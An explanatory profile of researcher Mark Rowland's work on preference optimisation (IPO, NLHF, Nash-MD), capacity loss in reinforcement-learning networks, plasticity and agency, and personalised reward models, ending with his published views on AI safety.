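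A lower τ would fix this pair. With τ at 0.05, the target is 10 and the final gap is 4, but the model may then move further from the reference on every other pair too. The objection is therefore more about a drawback of regularisation than a mistake in IPO, and DPO also did badly on the same measure. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs when validation loss was lowest. They don't recommend using this kind of ordering to measure quality. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, and in their tests better ordering was associated with worse generated text once the model had moved far from the reference.

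*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises another problem. IPO controls the relative probability of two responses, but not how close each stays to its original probability. Both could become a hundred times less likely without changing h, and the lost probability would go to responses that nobody has rated. The proof that IPO has a single best policy excludes this by assuming that the data policy can produce every response the reference policy can. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that without this assumption there can be infinitely many solutions. This problem matters in practice because a finite dataset for a language model leaves out almost all possible responses.

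### Nash learning from human feedback

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but still measures a policy against a fixed opponent, the policy that produced the data. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), again including Rowland, let the opponent change. They train a preference model, which takes two responses and gives the probability that a person prefers the first. Two policies then play a game in which each policy's payoff is the predicted probability that a person prefers its response. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) aims to find the equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

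Their main example has three responses, A, B and C, and three groups of people. The groups can be sized so that 30% of people always prefer B to A, 35% always prefer A to C, and 35% always prefer C to B. Each group is evenly split on the other two pairs. Overall, 65% prefer B to A, 67.5% prefer A to C, and 67.5% prefer C to B, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison scores A highest, because A wins 51.25% of its comparisons on average. Without a KL penalty, RLHF then produces A every time, although almost two-thirds of people prefer B. If the first group grew to just over a third of the population, RLHF would switch entirely to B. The equilibrium chooses A and B with probability 0.35 each and C with probability 0.30. Each response wins exactly half the time against this mixture, which changes only slightly when the group sizes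 do.

Munos and colleagues believe that the mixture better reflects the diversity of people's preferences, which is a judgement about fairness rather than a mathematical result. The mixture takes no account of who is asking, so it can't give each person the answer they like best. Rowland's 2025 work on individual preferences is more relevant to that problem.

Average reward and win rate can rank two policies differently even when preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that gives the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one otherwise has an average score of 0.73, while a policy that always gives the middle response has an average of 0.69. But people prefer the second policy's response 50.5% of the time.

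### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

In the regularised game, a policy's payoff is its probability of winning, minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy μ, plus τ times the opponent's divergence from μ. These penalty terms have the same form as the ones that stopped the cycling in the 2020 work on games. In Stratego, the reference policy had to change because the penalty was only a means of reaching the equilibrium of the original game. For a language model, it can stay fixed because staying close to the original model is part of the aim.

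Munos and colleagues proved that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, and devised an algorithm called Nash-MD to find it. Each update first mixes the current policy π with the reference, using a learning rate η:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ).

It then raises the probability of responses that do well against the mixture:

new π(y) ∝ m(y) × exp(η P(y preferred to m)).

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the learning rate shrinks at the right speed, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T updates is at most

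8/(τ²(T + 1)).

At τ = 0.1, about 80,000 updates guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01. The guarantee applies to the latest policy rather than an average of earlier ones, so training doesn't require storing old copies of the language model. But it assumes a separate, exact probability for every response, and like Rowland's proofs about quantile learning, it doesn't carry over to neural networks.

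For neural networks they used an approximate version, which they tested on summarising Reddit posts. PaLM 2 Large, a large language model, judged the summaries and preferred the best variant's to those of an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. That variant played against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference. A variant that played only against itself was preferred to the baseline 48.9% of the time, and one that played only against the reference was preferred 14.8% of the time.

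These figures are weak evidence that NLHF is the better method. The RLHF baseline used a reward model and the others used a preference model, so differences in the quality of those models could explain the result. The researchers also gave all the NLHF variants the same training settings instead of tuning each one. They say they did not set out to show that any method was superior.

### Joining the two methods

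*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024, with Rowland as fourth author) shows a close connection between IPO, which learns from a fixed dataset, and NLHF, which learns from a game. The best IPO policy is proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y preferred to the data policy)/τ). In the online version of IPO, the current policy π generates both responses and a preference model picks the winner, so π is also the data policy. A policy that satisfies the formula is therefore the best reply to itself, which makes it the equilibrium of NLHF's regularised game.

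The average update is also the same as in self-play, where a policy improves against a copy of itself. IPO's individual updates can be less noisy, because it adjusts the probabilities of both responses at once. Online DPO generally has a different solution. When there are only two possible responses, it agrees with IPO only if people have no preference between the responses. The researchers also proposed IPO-MD, which keeps the IPO loss but draws responses from a Nash-MD mixture of the current and reference policies.

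### Work that followed in 2025 and 2026

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO-MD to train models for safety and justifies the choice as the original IPO paper did, by arguing that bounded preferences can't overwhelm the KL penalty. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) extended NLHF to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They kept the game but replaced the squared loss of an earlier Nash method with a logistic one like DPO's, and reported better results than existing preference-based methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion. These results support the game more than IPO's loss.

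In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) credit the IPO paper with starting the study of general preferences in language-model fine-tuning. Their method needs no fine-tuning, so it works even when the developer can't change the model's parameters. It draws several responses from an existing model, compares every pair with a preference model, and solves a linear program for the equilibrium among them. On the Reddit summaries, it matched a fine-tuned model's win rate. They also proved that the worst-case distance from the true equilibrium grows with the preference model's error, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

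Hosseini and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Maura-Rivero and others that connects NLHF with voting theory. NLHF's equilibrium approximates a "maximal lottery", a voting rule that chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative is preferred to the lottery on balance.

### Credit for the preference papers

The NLHF title page lists nine of the paper's 18 authors, including Rowland, as equal contributors. Rowland is second of seven authors on the 2023 IPO preprint and on the title page of the published paper. The conference website and ML Anthology list the published paper as Gheshlaghi Azar, Guo and colleagues (2024), with Rowland fifth. Neither paper's title page lists who did which part of the work.

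## What is Rowland's present role, who are the collaborators, and are there public views on AI safety?

In May 2026, Rowland's home page still listed Rowland as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and dblp places Rowland in London. Rowland describes interests ranging from mathematical convergence theory to large-scale applications of deep reinforcement learning. The page lists eight selected publications, all from 2024 or earlier. Six are about distributional reinforcement learning and two are about human preferences.

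The selection leaves out at least one prominent project, AlphaProof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that learns to write proofs a computer can check. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, when it and a geometry program solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard. A Mark Rowland is among the paper's 34 authors. He is probably the same person, since the three other Mark Rowlands in dblp are at a university in Galway, a company in Dublin and the accountancy firm PwC.

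### Collaborators

ML Anthology lists 58 papers by Rowland, not counting four workshop versions of papers that also appear in final form. Rémi Munos co-wrote 29 of them and Will Dabney 23, and at least one of the two co-wrote 38. Yunhao Tang co-wrote 19, Michal Valko 15 and Marc Bellemare ten. Bilal Piot and Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar co-wrote five each, and four of Piot's five are about human preferences. The list omits the textbook and the Stratego paper, so some of these counts are slightly low.

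Dabney was still at Google DeepMind in 2025, according to the title pages of two papers co-written with Rowland. Bellemare is now chief scientific officer of Reliant AI, a start-up based in Montréal and Berlin. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds Bellemare's chair at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, and lists Bellemare as an adjunct professor at McGill University.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

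Most of Rowland's proofs about learning algorithms don't cover neural networks, but Rowland has also studied how the networks themselves can fail, with Dabney and Clare Lyle, who was then at the University of Oxford. A network that learns to label photographs has fixed correct answers, while a reinforcement-learning agent's targets keep changing because it learns from its own estimates and every change in its policy changes the returns. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) found that training on a long series of targets can leave a network less able to learn new ones.

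They measured this "capacity loss" by training a network from its current weights on a new random function for a fixed amount of training, then recording the remaining error. They first used 1,000 images of handwritten digits. A second network with random weights supplied a target number for each image, and they replaced it with a new random network 30 times. Small networks got worse and worse at fitting the new targets, while very large ones, with about a million parameters, got better.

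They then tested saved copies of three Atari agents, including QR-DQN, the quantile agent from Rowland's internship. In most games, copies from later in training were modestly worse at learning random targets.

The damage could be much greater in games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. An Atari network turns each screen into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer uses them to make predictions. Lyle and her co-authors counted how many independent directions the features span, ignoring very small ones. If this "feature rank" falls to zero, the final layer can hardly tell one screen from another. Until an agent finds a reward, predicting zero everywhere is accurate, so the network can fit its targets well while its features collapse. The features collapsed in several agents, most dramatically in QR-DQN.

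In the games where Rainbow, a stronger Atari agent, scored below humans, it usually got less than half the human score when its feature rank was low. This correlation can't show that the collapse in rank caused the poor play. Better evidence comes from a version of *Pong* with fewer rewards, where the agent began to learn only after its features had recovered, but this was a single run.

Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), adds ten extra outputs to the network and penalises the sum of

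(gᵢ(x; θ) − β gᵢ(x; θ₀))²

over those outputs. Here gᵢ(x; θ) is extra output i for screen x under the current parameters θ, θ₀ is the parameters before training, and β is 100. To keep the penalty low, the network has to retain features that vary from screen to screen.

InFeR improved Rainbow's overall results across 57 Atari games, mainly in games where Rainbow had been far below human level. The gain on *Montezuma's Revenge* was striking because researchers usually blame failure there on poor exploration. A simpler agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions never scored in that game without InFeR, but with it overtook the standard Rainbow agent late in training.

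Lyle and colleagues also tested whether random features alone explained the gain. Rainbow played no better when they gave it the features of an untrained network, so InFeR must also help by changing how the earlier layers learn. InFeR slowed progress in some games, including *Asteroids*. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced that deficit, and in some cases removed or reversed it.

### Plasticity and empowerment

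Researchers often call the ability to keep adapting "plasticity". In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) proposed a definition that applies to any agent, with or without a neural network. Rowland, Dabney and Lyle, who had by then joined Google DeepMind, are among the 16 authors. The definition builds on empowerment, a measure from 2005 of how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. Plasticity is the reverse, how much an agent's observations influence its actions.

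Both use directed information. Over n steps, the directed information from actions A to observations O is

I(A₁; O₁) + I(A₁, A₂; O₂ | O₁) + … + I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | O₁, …, Oₙ₋₁).

Each term measures how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the latest observation, given the earlier observations. If an agent flips a switch at random and the switch fully controls a light, every step adds one bit. Plasticity instead adds up the influence of observations on actions. The researchers extended the measure to any two periods, so one can calculate, for example, how much an agent's early observations influence its later actions.

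In their framework, an agent is a rule that turns the history so far into an action, and an environment is a rule that turns it into an observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns an agent into an environment and vice versa, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment. If Alice has more chips, she can make more kinds of bet, which increases her empowerment and Bob's potential plasticity.

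This equality follows almost directly from the definitions. The paper's other main result is a limit: over the same period, an agent's plasticity and empowerment can't add up to more than the information that its actions and observations could share. With two possible actions and two possible observations, that is ten bits over ten steps. (The paper's formula counts one step too few.)

The researchers illustrate the trade-off with an imagined mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn the most from watching the light. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. In the rooms between, the light is partly random and partly controlled by the lever. Despite this trade-off, an agent well below the limit can increase both learning and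 control, and any agent can alternate between periods of each.

This kind of plasticity differs from the capacity that Lyle, Rowland and Dabney measured in 2022. A frozen network, which can no longer learn, still has plasticity if its actions depend on what it observes. An agent learning a fully deterministic game has none, however much it improves, because its own past actions already determine everything it observes. Abel and colleagues discuss the deterministic case and suggest variants that measure how observations influence an agent's policy or memory instead of its actions. They ran no experiments, and name finding efficient ways to estimate the quantities as a next step.

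### What counts as an agent

They also speculate that a system is an agent exactly when it has some plasticity and some empowerment. A working thermostat would usually qualify, because it responds to the temperature and changes it. Three months earlier, the same 16 researchers had argued in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on choices the observer has to make first.

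It starts from four conditions for agency, based largely on a 2009 account by Xabier Barandiaran and others. An agent must have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. The researchers argue that each condition depends on a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the first condition, since the person's boundary can reasonably include or exclude the stick. For the second, methods that look for the source of an action in a causal model can give different answers depending on the model's variables. Goals are difficult because almost any behaviour fits one. A broken thermostat that always sets 20°C could have the goal of setting 20°C, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.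 Adaptation is difficult because a fixed rule that turns on the heating when a room is cold responds to the temperature but never changes.

These examples show that people can reasonably choose different frames, but not that every frame is equally good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when doing so helps explain or predict it, which might favour some frames over others. The researchers leave open how to choose a frame, and call their argument purely philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. The plasticity test also needs a frame, because applying it requires deciding what counts as the system's actions and observations.

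### Reward models for individual people

RLHF and NLHF normally train one policy for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), on which Rowland is fourth of nine authors, illustrates the drawback with a simple example. If 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another, a policy that always gives the first answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. A model that tailored its answer to each person could satisfy them all.

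Their reward model gives person h's score for response y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Everyone shares the same features φ, but each person has their own weights w. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and one response scores 3 and 0 on them while another scores 1 and 2. Someone with weights of 1 and 0 would prefer the first response 88% of the time, but someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.7 would prefer it only 27% of the time. In practice the model learns the features from comparisons, so they don't come with names. Training requires an anonymous label showing which rater made each comparison. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, which is a standard statistical problem that needs little data.

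Each person's preferences still follow the Bradley–Terry assumption, so the model can't represent one person with cyclic preferences. But because different people have different weights, it can represent a population whose majority preferences are cyclic.

The researchers also proved a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the main term is proportional to

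√((V₁/n + V₂)/m),

where V₁ is the average variance of the error within a person and V₂ is the variance between people. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first part. If V₁ is 0.1 and V₂ is 0.05, collecting 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 people makes this term almost six times smaller than collecting 100 from each of ten people. Such a spread isn't always feasible, and learning a particular rater's weights takes more than one comparison. If everyone agrees, an ordinary reward model may need less data.

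For their main experiments, they trained a two-billion-parameter language model on comparisons by 60 simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. They then tested the model on 500 new simulated users. It predicted a user's choices 55% of the time after one comparison, 71% after ten and 79% after 90. With ten comparisons, adapting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not improve its predictions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which were given the ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

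These tests favour the new method, because the simulated users combine their likes and dislikes in the same additive way as the model. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated users with reward models that other developers had trained on real people's preferences. Their method matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases, but they had removed the examples on which the replacement users largely agreed. On another benchmark, it scored about the same as an earlier personalised method (61.6% against 61.5%). None of these experiments tested predictions of real individuals' choices. Two other groups proposed the same design at about the same time.

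### Public views on AI safety

Rowland's home page lists no talks, interviews, open letters or posts about AI risk or governance. Several papers Rowland co-wrote discuss alignment or safety, but the views in them are joint positions shared with the co-authors. In one, Barreto and colleagues argue that a single reward function is unlikely to be a good choice where people disagree strongly. They also suggest that developers could add features for agreed standards, such as safety and factual accuracy, to the ones the model learns.

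The plasticity paper mentions safety mainly as a direction for future research. Rowland and his coauthors argue that an agent needs enough plasticity to adapt and enough empowerment to steer, and they hope that studying the balance will help people design safe agents. They cite safety research that treats an agent's influence in quite different ways. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment in 2017 as a replacement for the three laws of robotics, while Alexander Turner and others warned in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power.
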